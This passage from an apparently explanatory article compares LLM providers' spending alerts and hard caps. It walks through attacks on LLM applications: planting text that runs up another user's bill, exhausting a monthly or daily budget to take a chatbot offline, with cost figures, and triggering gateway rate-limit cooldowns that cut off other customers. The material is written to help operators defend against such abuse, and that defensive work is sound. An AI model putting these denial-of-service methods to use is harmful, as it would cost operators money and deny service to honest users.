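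If an application charges by usage and its price for each request always covers what it pays the model provider, an attacker can't make it lose money by sending long requests from a paid account. The attacker can still plant text that runs up another user's bill, and honest users have to keep track of their usage. Many people prefer a fixed price for that reason, so a company that charges by usage may lose customers to one that doesn't.

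### Which spending controls stop requests

Providers use similar names for settings that behave differently. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification but let requests continue, from hard limits, which make requests fail. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a limit for each workspace that stops requests once it is reached.

| Control | What happens when spending reaches it |
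|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard limit for an organisation or project | Requests fail until the next monthly cycle or until someone raises or removes the limit |
| OpenAI prepaid balance | Requests fail until the customer adds credit |
| Anthropic's cap for the customer's tier | Requests fail until the first of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher cap |
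| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Requests fail until the stated date or until someone raises or removes the limit |
| Mistral workspace limit | Requests fail until the next billing period or until someone raises the limit |

OpenAI also assigns each organisation a monthly usage limit, which the customer can't raise without approval. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists a separate error code for each reason the API stops requests, so an application can distinguish an exhausted balance from a limit that its owner set.

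These controls have changed over time. When OpenAI introduced monthly caps for projects in May 2024, it stated on the settings page that it would reject requests above the cap. The developer Willison (2024) wrote that this finally made it possible to publish a demo without risking "accidental bankruptcy". Users later found that they could no longer rely on the setting. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, one user explained that a budget was "not a hard cap on API spending". A user in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* remembered an earlier version that stopped requests slightly above the limit. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the current hard limits to 22 July 2026. A company that set a budget before then should check whether it only sends alerts.

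A hard limit can also miss some spending. Anthropic's limit on an account's default workspace might not count or stop use from its web console, its managed agents, or some people using Claude Code. The organisation's limit covers all of these. Customers who use Anthropic's platform through Google Cloud or AWS can't set a limit on the default workspace.

Enforcing a spending cap takes time because the provider has to add up usage first. OpenAI says spending can slightly exceed a hard limit, but doesn't say how long the delay is. An account can exceed its cap by up to its maximum spending rate multiplied by the delay. With a ten-minute delay, an account limited to $8 a minute could overshoot by $80, and one limited to $64 a minute by $640. A limit on tokens per minute therefore reduces the possible overshoot by limiting how fast an account can spend.

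### When a spending cap becomes an outage

A hard cap prevents a larger bill by stopping the service. An attacker can therefore shut down a company's chatbot by exhausting its budget. At $0.801 per long request, about 625 requests sent one per minute would use up a $500 monthly cap in a little over ten hours. If the attack starts on the first of the month, the chatbot could be offline for the other 29 days unless someone raises the cap.

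A daily cap shortens the outage. Divided over 30 days, the same budget allows $16.67 a day, which 21 long requests use up in about 20 minutes. The chatbot comes back the next day, so the attacker has to repeat the attack every day to keep it offline. The operator also gets time to find the cause. But a busy day of legitimate use can also shut down the service, even if the company would have stayed well within its monthly budget.

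Separate budgets confine the damage to the project under attack. A company can give its public chatbot its own project and budget so that visitors can't spend the money its staff need for other work. This works only if the project limits add up to no more than the organisation's limit. If an organisation has a limit of $1,000 and five projects with limits of $300 each, attacks on three projects could use $900 and leave $100 for the other two, even though no project exceeded its limit.

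Rate limits can cause the same problem on a much shorter timescale. Some companies share a gateway, a program that passes their requests to a model provider. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) found that one customer's burst of requests could trigger rate-limit errors, after which the gateway stopped using the affected routes for a cooldown period and other customers lost access. In tests on a single computer, the outage lasted about 12 times as long as the burst with a five-second cooldown and 98 times as long with a 40-second one. These ratios depend on how quickly that computer handled requests, so they might be quite different on a real network.

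An operator can reduce the service before stopping it, for example by lowering the output cap, requiring visitors to sign in or switching to a cheaper model. An application that runs on GPT-6 Astra could switch to GPT-6 Luna after spending 90% of a $500 cap. An attacker would then have to request about 3,100 long answers, instead of 31, to use up the remaining $50, but honest users would get weaker answers.
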